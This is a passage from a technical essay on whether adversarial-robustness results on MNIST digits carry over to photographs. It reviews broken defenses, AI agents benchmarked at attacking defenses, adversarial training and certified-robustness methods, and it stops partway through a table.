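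The CIFAR-10 test rules out Sabre's image processing as the source of the rounded version's 79% robust accuracy on MNIST. The MNIST result alone might have suggested that the processing worked. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network for this test himself, using the published code, but he later broke the Sabre authors' own network as well. That network used a different rounding step, with eight levels, and appeared to have 90% robust accuracy because the rounding reduced the gradient to zero. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack ignored the rounding while computing gradients.

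### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of 0s and 1s, one for each of l evenly spaced thresholds. For a pixel value x, the entry at position k is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018. With ten levels, it turns a pixel of 0.66 into 1111110000. They wanted to make networks less linear, so that many small changes to the input would no longer add up to a large change in the output.

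On digits, the code gives a network all the information it needs to threshold the pixels. The fifth of the ten entries shows whether a pixel is above 0.5, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot change that entry for a pixel that is empty background or full ink. A network that used only this entry would be as well protected as one whose input pixels were rounded to 0 or 1. No entry is similarly safe for photographs. If their pixel values were evenly spread, an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 could change at least one entry for about 56% of pixels.

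Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested Buckman and colleagues' encoding on CIFAR-10 with a new attack. Without adversarial training, the attack reduced robust accuracy from the reported 50% to 0%. With adversarial training, it reduced robust accuracy from the reported 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had made training worse because the attack used to generate the training examples was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

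The original results already gave reason for doubt, because adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues did not test on MNIST when a defense was also claimed to be robust on a larger dataset, so they give no MNIST figure for thermometer encoding. The reasons to expect it to work on digits are the pixel count and the measured success of simple thresholding.

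### A separate model for each digit

ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), the classifier by Schott and colleagues, depends on a different property of MNIST. It learns what images of each digit look like, whereas an ordinary network learns which label to give an image. ABS has ten models, one per digit. To classify an image, it finds the closest image that each model can generate, then picks the digit with the best match.

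The approach uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of digit y given image x is proportional to p(x|y)p(y). The term p(y) is how common the digit is, and p(x|y) is how likely an image of that digit is to look like x. To estimate p(x|y), Schott and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on images of digit y alone. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z, and a second network, the decoder G, turns z back into an image. Values of z near zero produce the most typical examples of the digit.

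An attacker could fool the encoder like any other network, so ABS uses it only during training. To classify an image, it searches for z directly. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Leaving out constants, the score of digit y is

s_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − D(z) ]

The first term measures how far the drawing is from the image, and σ sets how much a mismatch counts. The penalty D(z) grows as z moves away from typical values, so the model cannot get a good score by drawing a very strange 8.

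ABS then turns the ten scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = (exp(αs_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αs_c) + η)

The constant α scales the scores, and η is a small positive number. If none of the ten models can generate anything close to the image, all the exponentials are tiny compared with η, and each digit gets a probability of about 10%. ABS therefore has low confidence on images of random noise, which ordinary networks often label with high confidence.

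The distance in the score also limits what an attacker can do with a small change. A change of ℓ2 length ε can move the image at most ε closer to any drawing or further from it. Suppose an image of a 3 is at distance 4 from the closest 3 that ABS can draw, and at distance 6 from the closest 8. Ignoring the penalty D, a change shorter than 1 cannot make the 8 the better match, because even a change of length 1 can at most raise the first distance to 5 and lower the second to 5. Ordinary networks have no such built-in limit, and their scores can change sharply over a short distance.

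### How well ABS did

Schott and colleagues compared ABS with five other classifiers. These included Binary ABS, which is ABS with thresholded input, and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with threshold | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
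| Nearest neighbor | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Challenge network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

ABS was by far the most robust in ℓ2 but did badly in ℓ∞. This is because it uses Euclidean distance, and a shift of 0.3 in every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, far more than ABS can tolerate. Adding a threshold, which turns ABS into Binary ABS, raised its ℓ∞ accuracy by 69 points and lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 41. Most of Binary ABS's ℓ∞ robustness therefore comes from the same property of MNIST pixels as the challenge network's.

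The good ℓ2 and ℓ0 results come from the drawing models but also depend on the data. Nearest neighbor, which only compares pixels with those of stored digits, came second in ℓ2 with 53%. This comparison works on MNIST because the digits are centered, have an empty background and vary in only a few ways.

The ABS figures are less certain than those for the challenge network, which outsiders attacked for years. Gradients are hard to compute through ABS's search for z, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate by adding attacks that estimate gradients from the outputs, attacks that use only the predicted label, and an attack designed for ABS that moves the image toward a drawing of the wrong digit. The attack designed for ABS reduced its ℓ2 accuracy to 85%, and all the attacks together reduced it to 80%.

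On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy on clean photographs, while the ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used reached 95%. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so this version's accuracy could not have exceeded 54% under any attack. Schott and colleagues say that ABS's use of one autoencoder per class does not scale to more complex data, and suggest using better generative models.

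The main obstacle is probably the variation among photographs of the same class, rather than their gray levels. Two photographs of dogs can differ in almost every pixel because the dogs have different poses and backgrounds. A model of 3s only has to reproduce one curved stroke, whereas a model of dogs would have to reproduce the pose and background before the remaining distance between its image and the photograph was much help in judging whether the animal was a dog.

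### Cleaning an image with a generator

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, also uses a model that can draw digits, but it leaves the decision to an ordinary classifier f. It has a single generator G for all ten digits. Before classifying an image, it replaces the image with the closest one that G can draw:

answer = f(G(z\*)), where z\* is the z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖

The defense relies on the generator not reproducing an attacker's changes, because they do not look like parts of a digit. Samangouei and colleagues attacked it with no limit on the ℓ2 size of the change. The attack succeeded on 30% of images against their weakest model and under 5% against their strongest. Those figures were a reason for doubt, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with a different digit, so a working attack should always succeed.

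Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator can produce and the classifier gets wrong. Their average ℓ2 distance from the originals was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for adversarial examples against the undefended network. If Defense-GAN always found the closest image its generator can produce, it would leave these images unchanged, and its accuracy would be 0%. In practice its search is imperfect and changes them slightly, which was enough to defeat this attack. A second attack, designed against the imperfect search, lowered accuracy to 55% with changes of up to about 4 in ℓ2 distance.

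The 55% accuracy is weak evidence that Defense-GAN works on digits. A change of length 4 is longer than the distance Goodfellow measured between the closest images of a 4 and a 9 (2.83), so accuracy this high suggests that the attack missed many adversarial examples. The defense's remaining robustness comes from a flaw in its search, so a better search would weaken it.

The Defense-GAN paper did not show that the defense worked on CIFAR-10, but PixelDefend applied a similar idea there. It moves each input toward a nearby image that is more probable under a model of photographs. PixelDefend reported 46% robust accuracy with an ordinary classifier, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

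### Defenses that failed on digits too

A later generative classifier was not robust even on MNIST. Li and colleagues published it in 2019, along with a version for CIFAR-10. For each possible label, the classifier draws ten random values of z, computes four scores for each value and combines them. It can also reject an image if the resulting probabilities look unusual.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which re-tested thirteen defenses and circumvented all of them, describes the first attempts to break this defense. The original attacks had failed to reduce accuracy to 0% on MNIST even at ε = 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image gray. Random changes within the usual budget of 0.3 then brought the MNIST model's accuracy below 50% after a few thousand tries per image.

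Much of this success came from the classifier's randomness rather than the changes to the images. The classifier uses random values of z, so it sometimes gives different answers for the same image, and it misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Using more random values would reduce this problem but make the classifier slower.

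The CIFAR-10 version passes each photograph through part of an ordinary trained network and models the resulting features instead of the photograph itself. This avoids the difficulty of generating photographs, but an attacker can then try to manipulate the network that computes the features.

AI-Guardian appeared at the same security conference as Sabre, a year earlier. Before classifying an image, it overwrites certain pixels with a fixed pattern. The network has learned to give images with this pattern a scrambled label, which the owner then unscrambles. The defense relies on keeping the pattern, its position and the scrambling secret from an attacker who knows the network.

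The AI-Guardian paper claimed 98% robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.25. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all the defense's secrets by studying the public network and comparing the defended model's outputs on chosen images. With these, a standard attack could make the official model give a chosen wrong label 92% of the time, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%, so it was no more robust than an undefended network.

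The AI-Guardian and Sabre papers both reported results that should have made reviewers suspicious. The AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image, which on MNIST would leave little or nothing of the digit. The Sabre paper reported 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guess. It also reported that attacks at ε = 0.3 succeeded more than 70% of the time against ordinary adversarial training on MNIST. The true figure was about 11%, and the error made Sabre appear to be a very large improvement.

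MNIST was not at fault in these cases. A competent attack on the same digits would have exposed each defense.

### How many failures can MNIST explain?

Most of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke were presented as working on photographs, so reliance on MNIST can explain only a minority of the failures. They examined nine defenses accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018, and tested six on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. The table compares the original and new accuracy of seven of the nine, with the original figure for adversarial training taken from Mądry and colleagues. The attack budgets differ between rows.

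| Defense | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Codes each pixel with thresholds | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image from patches or from some of its pixels | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes the size and adds a random border | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
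| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made with an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Two more methods failed on CIFAR-10. One randomly switched off parts of the network and had originally been tested only against attacks that take a single gradient step. The other detected adversarial examples and was not intended as a defense. Seven of the nine methods depended on masked gradients. Of these, the six tested on photographs kept less than 10% accuracy, while Defense-GAN, the only one tested on digits, kept 55%. This is weak evidence that digits are easy to defend, because it rests on one defense with an unusual obstacle to attack.

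The original evaluations of those six methods already used harder datasets than MNIST and still overestimated robustness. So did evaluations of later defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tests one that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so that small changes to the image make the output jump unpredictably. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the defense's reported accuracy under attack was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. The re-test lowered these figures to 0% and 0.16%. The paper also re-tests a detector that checks how an image's scores change when noise is added. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 71.4% to 0%.

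Evaluating a defense requires both a strong attack and a harder dataset than MNIST. Even a perfect attack on MNIST would not reveal that rounding pixels to two levels fails on photographs. MNIST is responsible for a misleading result only when a defense withstands good attacks on digits but fails on photographs, as this rounding does.

### Re-tests with AI

AI systems have reduced the work of re-testing defenses. For the attack on AI-Guardian, GPT-4 wrote all the code, while Carlini supplied the ideas and corrected mistakes. He found that the model sometimes produced working code from vague instructions faster than he could have written it.

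*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents attack defenses without a human directing each step. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a course for students. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must change the images within the usual budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the unchanged images.

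The best single agent broke 21% of the published defenses, and a different one broke 75% of the student exercises. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a newer model broke 30% of the published defenses in the conference version of the paper. They broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the exercises by combining several agents. Current agents program much better, so these percentages are probably out of date.

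The agents broke several defenses that people had broken before. One was MagNet, which rejects unusual images and moves others closer to the training data. The agents reduced its accuracy from 71.1% to 0.1%. Variants of adversarial training were more robust. Three of them, TRADES, AWP and MART, still had between 57% and 62% accuracy when attacked by the most successful agent.

A defense that survived the agents' attacks is not necessarily robust. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack is not a definitive break, since they may have simplified a defense or chosen poor settings for it. The scores are published without the dataset each defense used, so they cannot show whether defenses on digits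 survived more often than defenses on photographs.

The main attraction of using an agent is that attacking one defense cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, a reviewer could run an agent against every submitted defense and might find bugs like those in Sabre's evaluation before publication.

### How adversarial training carried over

Adversarial training is the defense from this period that has improved most clearly on photographs. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the CIFAR-10 accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for PGD training. They could not substantially reduce the accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training either, but that accuracy was much lower. Cascade training, which saves time by using single-step attacks for part of training, kept only about 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where PGD training kept more than 70%.

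*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 robust models from RobustBench, which tests each model with the same combination of four attacks. The table compares the best of these models with the two networks from the 2017 challenges. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, challenge network | 0.3 | 98.8% | 88.0% |
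| CIFAR-10, challenge network | 8/255 | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best on RobustBench | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, best on RobustBench | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, best on RobustBench | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The gap in robust accuracy between digits and photographs has shrunk from 44 points to about 13, but the comparison still favors photographs because their perturbation budgets are much smaller. The ImageNet budget, for example, is about a nineteenth of the MNIST budget. The best networks are also unusual, since the 98 CIFAR-10 models Bunzel examined for ℓ∞ attacks averaged 53.44% robust accuracy.

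As of July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Amini and colleagues rank first on all three natural-image datasets in the table with MeanSparse, which modifies a network's internal features after training. Their CIFAR-10 result is less than two points above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in the same year.

Larger networks and more training images produced much of the earlier improvement. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes studies in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with network size and training set size. Generative models made most of the additional images, and better synthetic images gave more robustness for the same amount of computation. Larger networks were generally more robust on ImageNet as well.

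These gains support the idea that a shortage of data was one reason robust training worked poorly on photographs. Ding and colleagues found that, without extra data, a wider CIFAR-10 network did no better on test images, but a larger network can use its capacity better when it has many more images to train on. A shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a small network reached 88% on digits with only 60,000 training images. Further scaling on CIFAR-10 is also forecast to level off at about 90%.

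Robust networks still lose more clean accuracy on photographs than on digits, where the challenge network lost only 0.4 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one, and on ImageNet the difference is 12.2 points. Some of the ImageNet difference comes from network design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

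## Do proofs of robustness carry over to natural images?

The methods for proving robustness also work on photographs, but they certify far fewer images. Recent networks have a certified accuracy of about 94% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and about 35% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gap comes from the data and from how networks have to be trained before anyone can prove much about them. Weak testing does not explain the high MNIST figure, because a better attack cannot overturn a proof. On CIFAR-10, an exact solver determined whether the network was robust on almost every image, so the low figure is not due to weak proofs.

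### Passing intervals through a network

An attack tries altered images one at a time, while a certificate covers all of them at once by tracking the range of values each unit in the network can take. The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) turned into a practical training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

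Each pixel starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε, which has midpoint x and radius ε. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b turns the midpoints μ and radii r into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, since the attacker may push every input in the harmful direction. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with 0. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

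Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, and a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Class A's score is h₁ + 0.1 and class B's score is h₂. On the clean image, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.

With ε = 0.1, both units have a radius of 0.2 before ReLU. The first ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second from −0.2 to 0.2. ReLU narrows the second range to between 0 and 0.2. Class A therefore scores at least 0.5 and class B at most 0.2, so the image is certified.

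With ε = 0.2, the two units' values before ReLU range from 0.2 to 1.0 and from −0.4 to 0.4. The interval bounds therefore show only that class A scores at least 0.3 and class B at most 0.4. This doesn't prove that class A always wins, even though no attack can succeed. Class A falls to 0.3 only if x₁ is 0.6, and class B reaches 0.4 only if x₁ is 1.0, so the two can't happen together. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the two units as independent, although both depend on the same pixels.

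### Tighter bounds and what they cost

An exact solver avoids this mistake by checking the on and off cases of each uncertain ReLU separately. In the example, only h₂ is uncertain. If it is on, A leads by 1.1 − 2x₂, and if it is off, A leads by x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. Both leads are at least 0.3 for every permitted change. With n uncertain units, there can be 2ⁿ cases. Solvers rule out many of them early, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with n.

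Convex relaxation is a compromise that *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) used to train networks. It replaces the bent graph of each uncertain ReLU with a triangle that contains it. In the example, the top edge of the triangle gives the bound h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)/2. Class A then leads by at least x₁/2 − 3x₂/2 + 0.4, whose lowest value is 0.1.

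| Method | Smallest lead proved for A at ε = 0.2 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.1 (no proof) | About two passes through the network |
| Convex relaxation | 0.1 | Passes for every input value and every uncertain unit |
| Exact solver | 0.3 | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n uncertain units |

The triangles turn the search for the worst case into a linear program. Solving one for each image and each wrong class would take too long, so Wong and Kolter derived a slightly looser bound that needs only one backward pass through a modified network. But they first had to find the range of every hidden unit, which takes most of the computation. Their small MNIST network took about five hours to train, at least a hundred times as long as ordinary training.

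Gowal and colleagues compared training times on another small MNIST network. One pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with seven-step adversarial training, and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

These methods prove little about networks that weren't trained for them. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, includes an MNIST network trained with PGD that kept 93.83% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3. An exact verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten test images. Failure to certify a network is therefore weak evidence that it is fragile.

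Certified training computes the loss using the lowest score the bounds allow for the correct class and the highest they allow for every other class, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Gowal and colleagues had to start at ε = 0 and raise the perturbation budget slowly. When they trained at a target of 0.4 without this gradual increase, no MNIST network exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the same accuracy that Sharma and Chen's adversarial training had collapsed to.

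Networks trained in this way adapt until the crude intervals are nearly exact. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the intervals alone gave an upper bound of 8.21% on the robust error, and an exact solver with ten minutes per image lowered that bound only to 8.05%.

### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

The table compares certified accuracies. The two middle rows come from Gowal and colleagues, who ran both methods themselves. In the last row, the MNIST figures come from *CTBENCH* and the CIFAR-10 figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

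| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation (Wong and Kolter) | 94.2% | – | – | – |
| Faster convex relaxation, 2018 | 97.0% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Interval bound propagation, 2018 | 97.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% |
| Recent methods | 98.4% | 93.9% | 66.0% | 35.5% |

Three of the recent figures come from MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with the loss on PGD examples. The 93.9% comes from CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds early in training.

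That 93.9% is higher than the challenge network's 88.00% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget. High accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations on MNIST can therefore be real, not just a result of attacks failing to find adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, verifier timeouts explain little of the low certified accuracy at 8/255. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, timed out on only 1.34% of test images, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. The true value is less certain at 2/255, where the verifier timed out on 6.58% of images and robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6%.

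Results at 8/255 have improved by only 3.5 points since 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods under equal conditions and found only marginal improvements at larger budgets since interval training began, though newer methods did clearly better than old ones at 2/255. They also showed that the common practice of tuning on the test images inflates published results.

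The gap in certified accuracy overstates how much harder photographs are to defend. The CIFAR-10 network with 35.5% certified accuracy classifies only 57.2% of clean photographs correctly, whereas the best network on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Nobody has proved the 75.28% figure, but better attacks are unlikely to bring it anywhere near 35%. On MNIST, the CROWN-IBP network still has 98.5% clean accuracy, so requiring a proof there lowers clean accuracy very little.

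### How much comes from the budget, the network and the data?

The budget has a large effect within each dataset, but it cannot explain why MNIST is ahead, because the MNIST budgets are larger. Even at 2/255, which is less than a tenth of the smaller MNIST budget, MTL-IBP certifies 32 points fewer images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Raising the budget fourfold also does more damage on photographs. The 2018 interval networks fell from 97.8% to 85.1% on MNIST between 0.1 and 0.4, and from 50.0% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 between 2/255 and 8/255. (At 0.4, many of the MNIST proofs protect a label that people would no longer give.)

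Network size accounts for a few percentage points of certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained three networks with about 8,000, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units, and their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were 27.1%, 27.7% and 32.0%. Larger networks also helped on MNIST, raising typical certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 from 75.1% to 83.7%. More recently, a wider version of the MTL-IBP network had 34.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly less than the standard version. The wider network also looked worse at 2/255, with 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images, so that comparison is inconclusive.

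Wong and Kolter provide the clearest evidence that the data matters. They trained the same network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, using a budget of 0.1 for both.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.3% | 68.4% | 65.5% |

The two datasets have equally many images of the same size, yet certified accuracy differs by 29 points. The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns, so at least 26 points of the difference do not depend on how tight the proof is. Much of the difference already appears in clean accuracy, which certified training lowered by 12 points on clothing and by less than one on digits.

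Robustness is hard to prove even for digits when the images are photographs. Gowal and colleagues tested networks on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network classified 94.9% of the images correctly, while a network trained with the interval method was provably robust on 62.4% of them at a perturbation budget of just 0.01.

Near-binary pixels help intervals in a specific way. Consider two ReLU units in a row:

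ReLU(0.4 − ReLU(0.7 − x))

Like the pair of soft thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, this expression is flat for background and for ink. At ε = 0.3, these units therefore reduce the range of an attacked background or ink pixel to zero width. A photograph's pixel at 0.5 keeps its full range. If a later unit adds up 25 such pixels with weights of 0.2, its range is five times as wide as each pixel's, and further layers can widen it again.

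It is unclear whether certified MNIST networks learn this pair of units. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their MNIST networks were sparse, with few weights far from zero, as in the challenge network. But the filters of their CIFAR-10 networks were also sparse, so sparsity alone does not show that a network has learned a threshold. Ding and colleagues obtained a much better bound after binarizing the digits, which is more direct evidence that gray pixels make proofs harder.

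### Why verification research kept using MNIST

Exact solvers could handle only small networks, which were already accurate on MNIST. Photographs required larger networks, so researchers had to accept looser bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, but an exact solver was too slow for it. Using interval bounds alone, they certified 6.13% of the images at a perturbation size of 1/255. This was better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy under PGD was 9.12%, so its true robust accuracy was somewhere between 6.13% and 9.12%.

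The best argument for MNIST is that it lets researchers compare an attack or a quick bound with the exact answer. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts on an image of an 8, with a budget of 0.1, and the network still classified it correctly. An exact solver then found a change within that budget that caused the network to classify the image as a 2. The change lay in a corner of the permitted region, while the gradient over most of that region pointed elsewhere.

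Such misses were rare. At ε = 0.1, PGD produced errors on 2.11% of the test images for their best network, and the exact solver showed that the true figure was at most 2.23%. PGD therefore missed at most 12 images out of 10,000, whereas intervals alone had only limited the number to 81. At ε = 0.3, PGD produced errors on 6.12% of images and the solver's upper limit was 8.05%, so PGD missed at most 193. The solver helped less at this budget because intervals alone had already limited the number to 209.

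MNIST is less useful for predicting which certification method will do better on photographs. Interval training beat convex relaxation on MNIST at every budget in the table. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two were level when Gowal and colleagues ran both, and "Scaling provable adversarial defenses", which introduced the faster convex relaxation, had reported 53.9% certified accuracy, more than interval training achieved.

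The yearly verification competition has mostly moved on. In VNN-COMP 2026, 13 tools tried to prove or disprove 3,618 statements about neural networks, grouped into 30 benchmarks. MNIST appears in three of the benchmarks that the report describes:

- one trains the same design of network on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10;
- one asks whether a network still recognizes digits that a generative model has sheared;
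- one takes problems from earlier competitions, some of them on MNIST, and rewrites the networks so that the same statements become harder to prove.

Together these make up about a tenth of the statements, and many of those concern other data. The remaining benchmarks include aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection, traffic signs and an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. A new benchmark for certified training uses only CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 statements in the main track, so exact verification is no longer confined to digits. However, the organizers deliberately chose some statements that the tool could not settle.

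New methods still often start with MNIST. *BernBRS* (2026), a paper on verifying an unusual type of network, uses MNIST alongside traffic signs and CIFAR-10 in its tests.

Verifiers can contain bugs, so a certificate is only as reliable as the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Solving small MNIST networks exactly is one way to catch such errors. The competition now also has benchmarks made for this purpose. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into neural networks, and another has counterexamples hidden where PGD is unlikely to find them. These test a verifier's correctness more directly than MNIST can, because the organizers know the right answer before any tool runs.

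## How should a dataset for testing robustness be chosen?

Success on a dataset is good evidence for a defense if defenses that fail elsewhere usually fail on that dataset too. MNIST does poorly by this standard for ℓ∞-bounded attacks, because rounding the pixels to black or white is enough to give high robust accuracy. It can still expose some bad defenses with little compute, and it is sensible for testing systems that read handwritten digits. Broader claims of robustness require tests on datasets that differ in whatever property might be making the defense look good.

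### Drop MNIST, keep it or use it as a first check?

The argument for dropping MNIST is that results on digits can be misleading about photographs, even when the attack is strong. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that rejects an image if the network's internal features for it are unlike those of training images with the same label. On MNIST, attackers who knew about the detector needed changes with a mean ℓ2 length of 3.81 to get past it, compared with 2.05 to fool an unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, because 80% of the adversarial examples had more typical features than the original photographs.

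Athalye and colleagues came close to this position when they chose not to test defenses on MNIST if those defenses were also reported to be robust on a larger dataset. This loses little, because a defense that fails on photographs is inadequate even if it works on digits.

Schott and colleagues took the opposite view, that MNIST is still unsolved by human standards. People can read a digit despite stray dots or a gray haze, but the best all-round classifier in their tests, Binary ABS, had only 39% accuracy against ℓ2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh also argued against abandoning MNIST yet. They reasoned that if networks cannot resist several kinds of change on such simple images, the same methods are unlikely to succeed on harder ones.

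These views are more compatible than they seem. Because MNIST is an easy task, a high score against ℓ∞ attacks alone is weak evidence of robustness. But people find the same images easy to classify, so a low score against several kinds of attack is still a real failure. MNIST can therefore remain a useful challenge under a harder threat model.

A third option is to use MNIST as a first check before testing on harder data. Similarly, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, recommend testing backdoor defenses on both simple datasets such as MNIST and complex ones such as ImageNet. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the image.

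### What the 2019 guide advises

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to decide first why they are testing a defense. The aim may be to stop real attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, or to compare machines with people. The guide contains no rule about which datasets to use or avoid, but the aim affects which data are suitable. A defense meant to stop real attackers should be tested on data like the system's actual inputs, such as emails or road signs. MNIST is better suited to comparing machines with people, who read nearly all of its digits correctly.

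The guide also tells researchers to justify their perturbation budget, which cannot simply be reused across datasets. People can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognizable.

If a defense works only on images, researchers should say so. Otherwise, they should briefly test it on another kind of data. Audio is the easiest to try because it also consists of many nearly continuous values, whereas text consists of separate symbols. Similarly, if a defense rounds pixels, researchers should state that it depends on near-binary images.

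Carlini and colleagues defend ℓp budgets by arguing that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against real attackers, although one that withstands small changes may still fail against them. The case for using MNIST as a first check is similar, since it assumes that a defense that fails on digits will almost certainly fail on photographs. Even if that is true, the check is useful only if a fair share of bad defenses fail on MNIST.

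### What a pass on MNIST is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a researcher could learn from such a check. Suppose that 10% of proposed defenses work on photographs, and that 95% of those also pass a test on MNIST, as do 60% of the rest. The table applies these rates to 1,000 defenses.

| | Pass on MNIST | Fail on MNIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on photographs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
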